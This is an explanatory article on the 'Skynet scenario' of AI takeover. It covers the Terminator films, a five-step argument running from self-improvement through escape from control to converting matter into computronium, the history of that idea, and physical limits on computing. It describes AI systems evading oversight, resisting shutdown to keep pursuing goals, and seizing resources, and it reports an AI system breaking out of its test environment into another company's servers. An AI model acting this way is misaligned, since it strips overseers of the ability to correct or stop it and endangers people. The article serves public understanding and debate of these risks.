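# The Skynet scenario: could a superintelligence turn matter into computers and displace humanity?

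## What is the Skynet scenario?

The Skynet scenario is the idea that an artificial intelligence could improve itself, escape human control, take the world's resources for its own ends, and kill, enslave or sideline humanity along the way. The name comes from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer, Skynet, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. People now often use the name for a broader scenario that adds two ideas not found in the films. One is a futurist idea that planets could become raw material for computers. The other is a philosophical argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather matter and energy.

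### What happens in the films

James Cameron's *The Terminator* opened on 26 October 1984. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* places its release at the height of the Cold War, when computers were spreading and President Reagan was promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles.

Most of what the audience learns about Skynet comes from one speech. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, has travelled back to protect Sarah Connor, whose unborn son will lead the human resistance, and he explains why a machine is trying to kill her. In the screenplay on the fan site Movie script stuff, he describes a new defence computer, "hooked into everything", that the military trusted to run it all. It grew intelligent, saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war, automated factories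 built patrol machines called Hunter Killers, and people were held in camps for "orderly disposal". Skynet kept some prisoners alive to load the bodies, including Reese, who shows Sarah the number a laser burned into his forearm.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from humans and "begins to learn at a geometric rate", a line that WTOP News quoted in *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press story. At 2:14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires on Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States, and three billion people die. The shutdown attempt slightly changes Skynet's motive from the first film (1984), in which Reese mentions no such attempt and Skynet attacks because it judges people to be a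 threat.

Skynet does not turn matter into computers in either film. Its factories make weapons, and the Earth of 2029 is a battlefield full of ruins. It wants resources only to win a war against people it fears, and it loses that war. The resistance has already smashed its defence grid by the time it sends the first Terminator back. Its use of slave labour is limited, but it still needs prisoners to carry corpses, so it has not fully automated its economy.

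### The terms

The version of the scenario that people seriously debate has no time travel or metal skeletons. It relies on a few terms, most of which have everyday counterparts.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some state of the world. A person shopping for dinner is an agent. A thermostat barely qualifies, because it has a target but only one fixed response. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans a path around the furniture comes closer. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone who wants to see her sister in another city, getting the train fare is an instrumental goal. She would also need the fare if she were travelling to a football match, which is why people with very different plans often want money.

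A misaligned system has goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. Similarly, if a call centre pays its staff for every call they close, some will learn to hang up on difficult customers, even though the managers wanted problems solved. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, in the Los Angeles Times, instead describes misalignment by its symptoms: models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. A system might show these symptoms without being misaligned, for example if a criminal told it to evade oversight, which is misuse. A misaligned system might also show none of them for as long as good behaviour served its goal. Neither description requires malice, because people come to harm by being in the system's way.

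A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster, but only at chess; a superintelligence would also outperform people by that sort of margin in chemistry, business strategy and persuasion. The Los Angeles Times uses the word interchangeably with "artificial general intelligence", which many researchers reserve for a system about as capable as a person, a much lower standard. The definition doesn't require a superintelligence to be kind or wise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including one that people would find pointless.

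### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the argued version runs as follows.

1. Self-improvement. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to produce a better AI, which then does the research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge built on it in 1993. After enough rounds the result is a superintelligence.
2. Escape from control. The system reaches a position in which nobody can correct it or switch it off. It might break out and copy itself to other machines. It might also never need to, if its engineers approve every change at first, then only the large ones, and eventually stop checking.
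3. A want for resources. Whatever the system's final goal is, more energy, material and computing power would help with it, so the system sets out to get them.
4. Conversion of matter. The system turns what it has acquired into things it can use, such as power plants, factories and computers. The extreme case is computronium, the futurists' word for matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can.
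5. Displacement. Humans lose control of the world's resources and of their own future, whether or not the system kills them.

Bostrom's best-known example illustrates the last three steps with a deliberately silly goal. As the Los Angeles Times retells it, an advanced AI instructed to make as many paper clips as possible could end up turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paper clip factories. Since the goal in this example is paper clips, the fourth step doesn't depend on a machine having a special preference for computation, although computers would be useful to almost any such project.

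The scenario requires misalignment, although misalignment is not a separate step in the chain. If a superintelligence gathered energy and built factories on behalf of people, in ways they endorsed, the result would be an industrial boom. Humans would be displaced only if the goals guiding the construction left no room for them.

Each step also depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain is a product:

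$$P = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2)\cdots P(s_5 \mid s_1,\dots,s_4)$$

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the full chain would have a probability of $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the calculation is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents the scenario as certain. Displacement could be more likely than the full chain, because it could also happen in other ways. People could build a superintelligence through ordinary research, without a runaway loop, and they could lose control of the world even if no machine ever turned matter into computers.

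### How far the two versions agree

| | Skynet in the films | The argued version |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Survival, against people it sees as a threat | Any final goal that more resources would serve |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware, then attacks | Irrelevant to the argument |
| Weapons | Nuclear missiles, then robot soldiers | Unspecified, and perhaps unnecessary |
| Outcome | War and death camps, then a human victory | Permanent loss of human control, with or without killing |

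The row on consciousness causes the most confusion. On screen, Skynet changes from a tool into a character when it becomes self-aware, so audiences reasonably assume that self-awareness causes everything that follows. "Machines aren't conscious" is therefore a fair objection to the film, but the argument doesn't require consciousness. A chess program protects its queen without, as far as anyone knows, having feelings about it. According to *10 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* ("ten scenarios of catastrophe through AI"), from the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, a system that can plan over long periods, has a goal and is capable enough to pursue it could treat people as an obstacle without hating or fearing them.

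The only motive the two versions share is avoiding being shut down. Viewers don't ask why Skynet resists this, because they assume it fears death as humans do. The argument needs an explicit reason, which is that staying on is an instrumental goal, since a machine that is off can't make paper clips.

The film and the argued version also differ over weapons. Skynet can start a nuclear war because the government has already given it control of the missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND researchers concluded in a report last year that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states put AI models into the decision chain, or if a model gained unauthorised access. Cameron's scenario therefore depends heavily on choices that governments can still refuse to make. The argued version names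 no weapon, so securing nuclear missiles does not refute it, but the lack of detail also makes it harder to test.

### Older versions of the story

In 1863, Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, described a version of the scenario in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, that he signed "Cellarius". He wrote that machines develop much as species do, and that humans are breeding their own successors. Over the ages, people would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected the captivity to be comfortable because the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build the next generation, so they would look after humans as farmers look after livestock. He saw that this dependence might not last, since people had every interest in building machines that reproduce. He closed by demanding the destruction of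 every machine, and added that if this proved impossible, human servitude had already begun.

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood, cheap and available everywhere. They rise up and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The robots then face a version of Butler's problem, because a human character has burned the formula for making them and they cannot produce any more of themselves.

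Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly paper on Turing's views, notes that he was targeting intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and some of the talk was probably a joke at their expense. He did not dismiss the prospect, however. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling it "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and mentions him alongside Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists who warned, some sixty years later, that creating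 AI might be the last big event in human history.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) brought nuclear missiles into the plot fourteen years before Cameron did. An American computer in charge of the arsenal threatens to launch missiles in order to rule the world, which it believes is for humanity's own good. GSMinfo classifies the film under AI that wants to save us. Of all these earlier stories, it comes closest to displacement without extermination, since people survive but no longer decide anything.

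### A warning and a put-down

People now use the name whenever a machine does something alarming. WTOP News reported that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July 2026 and the news that an OpenAI system had got out of its test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The same story says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". In September, *AI* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, retold the plot of *Terminator 2* beside warnings from AI researchers. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The article conceded that nobody claims to have built Skynet. It described the worry as a system able to acquire resources, copy itself, improve itself and pursue a goal in ways its makers had not foreseen, which covers most of the five-step argument.

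People also use the name for quite different dangers. WTOP News quotes a Reddit user who said Skynet had arrived in the form of Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. Cameron himself told an interviewer in 2023 that the weaponisation of AI was the biggest danger. In these cases machines help carry out human goals, which is little evidence about whether a machine would pursue goals of its own. In 2018 Russell and several colleagues complained that senior defence officials were dismissing the risks of autonomous weapons on the grounds that the "Skynet thing" was unlikely, though the two risks were unrelated.

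The name "Skynet scenario" can be used as a put-down. The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) grants that fictional futures sometimes come true, but denies that people today are "living in the plot of The Terminator". The linguist Emily Bender is more dismissive in Vesti.bg's *Пророчеството на „Космическа одисея“* ("The prophecy of *Space Odyssey*"). She says today's systems have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction apart from the marketing.

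In a September 2026 Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, said the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". He called them "sci-fi", said they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking", and added that they tempt the leading AI companies because they help with recruitment.

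The point about recruitment has some merit, because a company that gains staff and prestige from describing its product as world-ending is an unreliable source on the subject. Readers should discount its claims, but the argument does not depend on them. Butler and Turing were not recruiting for an AI company, and Jacob Coxon, who has been warning about extinction this autumn, resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly.

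Calling the scenario "sci-fi" does not settle whether the argument for it is sound, even if someone has made up a plot with a similar ending. Jules Verne sent his travellers to the Moon from a giant cannon. The cannon would have killed them, but people later reached the Moon by rocket. Likewise, an incident's resemblance to a film is not in itself evidence that the rest of the plot will follow. To refute the argument for the scenario, a critic has to show that one of its steps is wrong, for instance by showing that self-improvement stalls early or that capable systems need not seek resources.

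Critics have a stronger objection than the argument's resemblance to the film, which is that it is hard to say specifically how a superintelligence would take over. Coxon more or less conceded this in September when he wrote, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." Cameron could simply show the missiles leaving their silos, but anyone who defends the argument has to explain how software on rented servers would come to control mines, factories and power stations that people currently own and guard.

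## What is computronium, and who proposed turning matter into it?

Computronium is the ideal computing matter in the scenario's fourth step. The word came from a small research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that wanted to simulate gases, magnets and other physical systems. The group had no plans to rebuild planets, but futurists who did adopted the word and changed its meaning.

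### Programmable matter

The MIT group studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold one of a few possible states. At every tick, all the cells change by the same rule, and a cell's next state depends only on the states close to it. In the best-known example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a cell is either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. Rules not much more complicated than these can imitate physics. If the states represent particles that hop from cell to cell and bounce off one another, enough of them together flow like a fluid.

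Ordinary computers ran these grids slowly. Margolus and Toffoli (1987), in *Cellular Automata Machines*, recalled that by 1981 this had become a serious obstacle to their experiments, so the group built its own hardware. One of the machines, CAM-6, was a card of mostly ordinary chips that plugged into an IBM personal computer. It held 65,536 cells and updated all of them sixty times a second. To find a cell's next state, the card used the states of the neighbouring cells as an address and read the answer from a table in memory, instead of doing arithmetic. In many experiments it performed about as well as a Cray-1 supercomputer.

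The design could also be made larger without slowing down, because a signal in a cellular automaton only has to reach the next cell in each clock cycle. In a conventional computer a signal may have to cross the whole machine in one cycle, and since no signal travels faster than light, a bigger machine needs a slower clock. Margolus and Toffoli estimated that within ten years it would be feasible to build a flat machine of a trillion cells, all updating every tenth of a nanosecond. A single processor made from a similar amount of hardware might need seconds to update them all once. The group never built anything on that scale.

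Toffoli gave a talk called "Programmable matter: Concepts and Realization" in Naples in October 1989, which Thearling (1989) mentioned to an online discussion group in *Recent Conferences with CA talks*. Toffoli and Margolus published a paper under the same title in 1991. They used "programmable matter" to mean a block of tiny identical processors, each communicating only with its neighbours, that can behave like a gas or a magnet depending on the rule loaded into it. In his CV, Toffoli (2021) describes CAM-8, the three-dimensional successor to CAM-6, as an embodiment of the concept. According to *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical*, engineers now mostly use the term for materials that change their own shape, which is quite different from what Toffoli meant.

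### Why Margolus expected crystals

In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1999) predicted that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be large "crystalline arrays of identical invertible computing elements".

The reasons for using a crystal are mostly practical. Identical elements in a regular pattern are easier to design, build, test and control than a mix of different parts. If a calculation is irregular, the programmer puts the irregularity into the software, and the data moving through the crystal can still form arbitrarily complicated patterns.

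The case for invertible elements is about heat. If every element gives off some heat, the total grows with the volume of the block, but all of it has to leave through the surface. For a cube with edge $L$,

$$\frac{\text{heat produced}}{\text{surface area}} \propto \frac{L^3}{L^2} = L,$$

so a cube with twice the edge has to push twice as much heat through each square centimetre. At some size it overheats. Part of this heat is the price of losing information. A common circuit called an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so someone who sees it output 0 can't tell which of three possible inputs produced it, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat for each bit lost in this way. An invertible computer loses nothing, because its present state always determines the state before.

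Margolus gave a simple rule, modelled on a magnet, that has this property. The grid is coloured like a chessboard, and the white cells stay fixed while the black ones update. A black cell flips between 0 and 1 if exactly two of its four neighbours are 1s. Those neighbours are all white and haven't changed, so repeating the step flips the same cells back. The rule also conserves energy, if energy depends on how many neighbouring cells agree, because a cell that flips agrees with two neighbours and disagrees with two both before and after.

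Margolus argued that frictionless mechanisms could, in principle, run rules like this one, and that a three-dimensional machine made of them would avoid the heat problem that usually limits a machine's size. Real mechanisms have some friction, so invertibility would allow much bigger blocks, but their size would still be limited.

He used the word here, writing that if the elements were as small as molecules, "a small chunk of this computronium" would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers of the time combined. He intended it for simulating turbulent fluids. He did not expect it to be a quantum computer, since he thought quantum effects would be too delicate to maintain across a large machine, except perhaps for very specialised work.

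### From imitation to optimisation

The word "computronium" was in print by 17 February 1990, when Science News' *Computronium* (1990) appeared with the subtitle "The 'Element' That Imitates". That makes the word at least eighteen months older than Ivan Amato's "Speculating in Precious Computronium", the 1991 article in *Science* with which histories of the word usually begin. The subtitle sums up the MIT meaning well, since computronium was a make-believe element that was useful because it could imitate other things. Amato's article likewise presented it as a material for modelling almost any real object.

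The word soon had a way to reach futurists, through nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *1989*, a history of the first Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology, lists Margolus among the speakers. When he wrote "computronium" ten years later, he cited his own chapter in a 1992 book edited by B. C. Crandall and James Lewis, which the Foresight Institute describes as the proceedings of that conference. Nanotechnology here meant building things molecule by molecule, and many of its enthusiasts were also futurists.

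In November 1998 the word came up on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to abolish ageing and other human limits. Christophe Delriviere liked the term and asked Eugene Leitl, another member, whether he had coined it. Leitl (1998) replied by pasting in the passage from Margolus. However, Delriviere already took computronium to mean matter optimised for computation, and he did not mention imitating physics in his question.

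*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length document that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the new meaning explicit. Its glossary defines computronium as matter "transformed from its natural state into an optimized, maximally efficient computer". Yudkowsky joked that a true Extropian would call this the natural state of matter. He wrote that what qualifies as computronium depends on the technology one assumes. He thought a nanocomputer built from sliding molecular rods was probably too primitive, although he put the output of a one-kilogram version at $10^{21}$ operations a second. His standard example was still the MIT idea of a three-dimensional cellular automaton in which each atom does some of the computing.

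Margolus used the word for a particular design, which engineers could build and find disappointing, while Yudkowsky used it for whatever computer ranks first, so the word would then apply to any better computer that came along. *Computronium*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps the ranking and leaves out the crystals. The new meaning also raised the question, which had not come up at MIT, of why any matter should be left in a worse arrangement if one arrangement is the best.

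### People who wanted the conversion

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw thinking machines as humanity's descendants. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day with simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to make reptile-like machines possible within ten years. *Pigs in Cyberspace*, his essay from about the same time, describes a much more distant future in which machines spread into space, compete for resources and use them ever more efficiently, until every bit of activity in the inhabited part of the universe is a meaningful computation. Moravec saw this as roughly the equivalent of a civilisation growing up.

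In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the conversion as the universe's destiny. He divided history into six epochs. In the last, when "the universe wakes up", intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns "dumb" matter into a medium for thought. In a 2010 film based on the book, Kurzweil suggested that computronium might fill the universe as early as the late 22nd century, and that the converted universe might be able to prevent its own natural end. That date relies on tiny robots that travel faster than light, for instance through wormholes, and nobody has found a usable wormhole. Even at the speed of light, reaching the far side of our galaxy would take more than 70,000 years.

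Robert Bradbury, who took part in the Extropians' discussions, was more interested in the engineering. In the late 1990s he worked out the matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He thought advanced civilisations would tend to become matrioshka brains, so astronomers might look for them.

*Computronium*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (JoshuaFox, 2012), names Hugo de Garis and the pre-2001 Yudkowsky as two more people whose views could make the conversion welcome. De Garis is an AI researcher who wrote a book in 2005 about a coming conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who don't. According to JoshuaFox, both men held a theory that values intelligence as such. On such a theory, making a planet think would improve it, and it would matter little who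 did the thinking.

Kurzweil, by contrast, expected people to merge with their machines, so the minds in the converted matter would in some form be ours. His plan did not include the kind of displacement this scenario involves.

### The same idea as a warning

People who worry about AI took up the futurists' idea of turning matter into computronium, but imagined an AI controlling it. In JoshuaFox's example, a machine whose only final goal is to solve a famous mathematical problem converts all the available mass into computronium, including people's share. He thought other goals could lead to a similar result, as long as the conversion didn't use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better in some other way. For example, a machine whose goal was to preserve coral reefs would have some use for computers, but it wouldn't make them out of the reefs. Popular versions of the scenario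 tend to leave out this condition.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) is the best-known dramatisation. It follows a family through the 21st century and beyond as machines dismantle the inner planets, including Earth, and rebuild them as computers around the Sun. The minds responsible are descended from human software and corporations, and the remaining humans call them the Vile Offspring. The new economy displaces humans without a Skynet-style war, because it becomes so fast and strange that nobody can take part in it and stay recognisably human. Those who are left move to Saturn and later farther out. Stross didn't intend the novel as a forecast, and in 2011 he published an essay arguing against the Singularity.

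The collaborative science-fiction setting Orion's Arm has an entry for the verb "compuform", meaning to turn matter into computronium. The entry credits the word to Stross, by way of a list of terms by the futurist Anders Sandberg. In that setting, compuforming is an old blue-chip industry.

### Grey goo and hedonium

Computronium is different from grey goo, though readers often confuse the two. K. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, introduced grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986) as tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch and could consume the living world if they got loose. These machines only make more of themselves, and they can't hide, bargain or wait for a better moment. Computronium is something that a planner has built for a purpose. The planner might well use self-copying machines to build it, so the early stages could look similar to someone standing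 nearby, but an opponent would be directing the machines.

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In a passage quoted on the web page *computronium*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is pleasure. The AI makes computronium and then runs blissful digital minds on it. To save capacity, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't strictly need, so the minds might consist of little more than reward circuitry. Here hedonium is the final goal and computronium is a means to it, but computronium would be the final goal for a thinker who values computation or intelligence for its own sake.

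### Is there a best arrangement at all?

In 2011 the physicist Suzanne Gildert published an essay called *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"*. "Unobtanium" is engineers' joke name for a material with perfect properties that nobody can get. She objected that no single arrangement of matter is best for every computation, because different computations run best on different hardware. Today's graphics processors, for example, are far better than ordinary processors at doing the same sum on thousands of numbers at once, but worse at a long chain of decisions that each depend on the last.

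The MIT group had already learned this with CAM-8, a dedicated machine that Margolus had expected to be about a thousand times as cost-effective as existing supercomputers for simulating matter on a grid. CAM-8 worked but had little impact. The method it was built for turned out to be less suited to turbulent flow than its supporters had hoped, interest moved to techniques that made better use of conventional computers, and most researchers stayed with supercomputers that had familiar software. Margolus could reply that a suitable cellular automaton can run any program, since it can imitate the circuits of an ordinary computer. But the imitation takes extra time and space, which reduces the efficiency that was supposed to be the point of computronium.

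Gildert's objection defeats the idea of one perfect substance, but it is much weaker against the idea of a best arrangement for a particular job. An agent with a definite goal has a specific mix of calculations to do, and it could divide its matter among several kinds of hardware suited to them. Orion's Arm describes computronium as a family of materials that differ from task to task.

However, the mix of specialised chips has to match the work. As a made-up example, suppose there are twenty kinds of calculation, and a specialised chip does its own kind ten times as fast as a general-purpose chip but can't do the others. An agent splits its matter evenly among chips for the twenty kinds. If its work is also split evenly and can run in parallel, the mix does ten times as much as general-purpose chips would. If all the work is of one kind, only a twentieth of the matter is in use, and the mix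 runs at half the general-purpose speed. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need to compute therefore has a reason to keep some of its hardware general, or to leave some matter unconverted until it knows more.

This is some reason to expect a slower or patchier conversion than the futurists pictured, but it doesn't protect the Earth much. The version of the Skynet scenario that people argue for requires only an agent that would gain more from a planet's worth of decent computers, even if they aren't the best possible, than from the planet's rock, soil and cities.

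## How much computing could a kilogram, a planet or a star provide?

How much a machine would gain by turning a planet into computers depends partly on physical limits on speed, memory and heat, which apply to computers of almost any design. A working machine is unlikely to come close to the limits on speed and memory. Heat is a much tighter constraint, and it affects which resources a machine would want.

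### The speed limit

A machine has to change its physical state in order to compute. When a bit flips from 0 to 1, the new state has to be fully distinguishable from the old one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change. Norman Margolus, of the MIT group, and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that

$$t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E},$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds, $E$ is the system's average energy in joules, counted from the lowest energy it can have, and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $1.05\times10^{-34}$ joule seconds. This allows at most $2E/(\pi\hbar)$ changes a second.

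The proof is short, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) includes a version of it. Quantum theory describes the system as a combination of energy levels $E_n$, each with a probability $p_n$. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time $t$ is

$$a(t) = \sum_n p_n\, e^{-iE_n t/\hbar},$$

and the two states are fully distinguishable when $a(t)=0$. For any $x \ge 0$, $\cos x \ge 1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$. Setting $x = E_n t/\hbar$ and averaging over the levels gives

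$$\mathrm{Re}\,a \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2Et}{\pi\hbar} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,a.$$

When $a$ is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so $2Et/(\pi\hbar)$ must be at least 1, which is the theorem.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the ultimate laptop. By $E = mc^2$, a kilogram contains $9.0\times10^{16}$ joules, so the laptop could perform at most $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors wouldn't change the total, because each would run proportionally slower.

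Only certain systems can reach this speed. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all of them, and excludes any system with some probability of being in every one of its possible states, a condition that thermal noise tends to produce. The physicist Stephen Jordan also disputed in 2017 that the theorem limits computing as such. He argued that energy alone doesn't cap the number of logical steps a second, and that deriving a cap also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals travel. Lloyd's figure is a useful benchmark, but it may not be the upper limit.

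### Why the ultimate laptop would be a fireball

Nearly all the energy in an ordinary kilogram is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. To run at full speed, the ultimate laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, mostly radiation. Lloyd estimated its memory by counting the states available to a litre of such radiation, and got $2.1\times10^{31}$ bits at a temperature of about 590 million kelvins. He compared the laptop in this state to a thermonuclear explosion, and said that "packaging issues alone" made it unlikely that anyone would build one.

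A more general limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. If $I$ is the number of bits inside a sphere of radius $R$ metres and $c$ is the speed of light, then

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}.$$

For a kilogram inside a sphere with a radius of five centimetres, the bound is about $1.3\times10^{42}$ bits, some sixty billion times the memory of Lloyd's fireball. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only $3.8\times10^{16}$ bits, or about five petabytes. By Lloyd's estimate, it would evaporate in around $10^{-19}$ seconds.

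The laptop would also be hard to cool. Every computer makes some errors, and correcting them produces heat. Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in $10^{10}$ operations. Even at that error rate, a machine the size of a milk carton would have to take in and give off $4.0\times10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concluded that it would have to run more slowly.

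His estimate for ordinary solid matter is more relevant to computronium. A kilogram contains about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit that flipped $10^{15}$ times a second, the kilogram would perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second. Moving data in and out would still be a bottleneck. At $10^{12}$ bits a second, reading even $10^{23}$ bits one after another would take thousands of years.

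### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum heat that a computer gives off for each bit of information it loses. The underlying laws of physics never merge two histories into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, the difference between the bit's possible pasts must survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

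$$E_{\text{bit}} = kT\ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, it is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules.

Dividing a power supply by this cost gives the largest number of bits it could erase each second:

| | Power (watts) | Erasures per second at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| A one-kilogram computer using a kilowatt | $10^{3}$ | $3.5\times10^{23}$ |
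| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | $1.2\times10^{17}$ | $4.2\times10^{37}$ |
| The whole output of the Sun | $3.8\times10^{26}$ | $1.3\times10^{47}$ |

If each of the $10^{40}$ operations a second in Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off $2.9\times10^{19}$ watts, about 240 times the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so it would vaporise long before it reached that speed.

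Existing computers are far less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports on a working paper by the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and two colleagues, who estimated that computers could become more than ten million times as efficient. They also estimated that computing used about $2\times10^{-7}$ of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 20 billion watts. If computing kept growing exponentially, it would need all of that sunlight in about a century, which means its power use would double every four and a half years.

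The working paper concludes that energy limits would restrict AI's ability to start runaway technological growth, since superhuman AI would have to arrive and transform civilisation before the energy ran out. This is a fairly weak objection to the Skynet scenario, because a century is a long time to develop such an AI and the shortage becomes severe only in the last few doublings. A system that was good at research could also look for some of the ten-million-fold improvement in efficiency before it needed more power stations.

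### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to invertible elements like those in Margolus's crystals. A standard example is a gate with three inputs and three outputs that flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged, so running it again restores the original inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, which returns its workspace to its starting state without erasing anything.

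The machine still uses energy to erase bits when it corrects errors or needs blank memory, and it also loses energy to something like friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) explain in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes, so a gate that works half as fast wastes half as much energy on each step.

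This makes extra hardware valuable. Suppose each operation gives off heat $b/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time it takes and $b$ is a constant. A machine with $N$ gates then performs $N/\tau$ operations a second and gives off $bN/\tau^2$ watts. If its cooling system can handle at most $P$ watts, its best speed is

$$\frac{N}{\tau} = \sqrt{\frac{NP}{b}}.$$

Doubling the number of gates in a reversible computer and running each one more slowly gives about 41 per cent more computing for the same heat. This can't go on indefinitely, because errors build up with time, and if a gate runs too slowly, the extra errors per operation outweigh the savings in friction. But a reversible computer limited by cooling could still use much more matter than an ordinary one.

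### The matrioshka brain

To use a star's whole output, a machine would have to surround the star with collectors. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, and usually picture a swarm of separate satellites, since a solid shell would be unstable. The satellites would absorb the star's light, use it, and radiate the same amount of power outwards as heat.

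The nested shells that Bradbury described in *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) amount to a Dyson sphere with several layers, each cooler than the one inside it. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) gives the example of a swarm at 300 K inside another at perhaps 100 K. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message on the Extropians' mailing list, each layer would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, and different layers could be made of different materials, such as diamond or silicon.

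The cooler layers have to be much larger, because the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Halving the temperature means that radiating the same heat takes sixteen times the area. A shell radiating all the Sun's power at 300 K would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. One at 10 K would need 810,000 times as much area.

Popular accounts present the nesting as a way to get more computing out of a star. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found that for computers at Landauer's limit it adds nothing. Let $L$ be the star's power, $T_*$ its surface temperature, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the temperatures of an inner and an outer shell. If the shells extract energy as efficiently as thermodynamics permits, their combined rate of computing is

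$$\frac{4L}{3k\ln 2}\left[\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_*}\right)+\left(\frac{1}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_1}\right)\right] = \frac{4L}{3k\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_*}\right).$$

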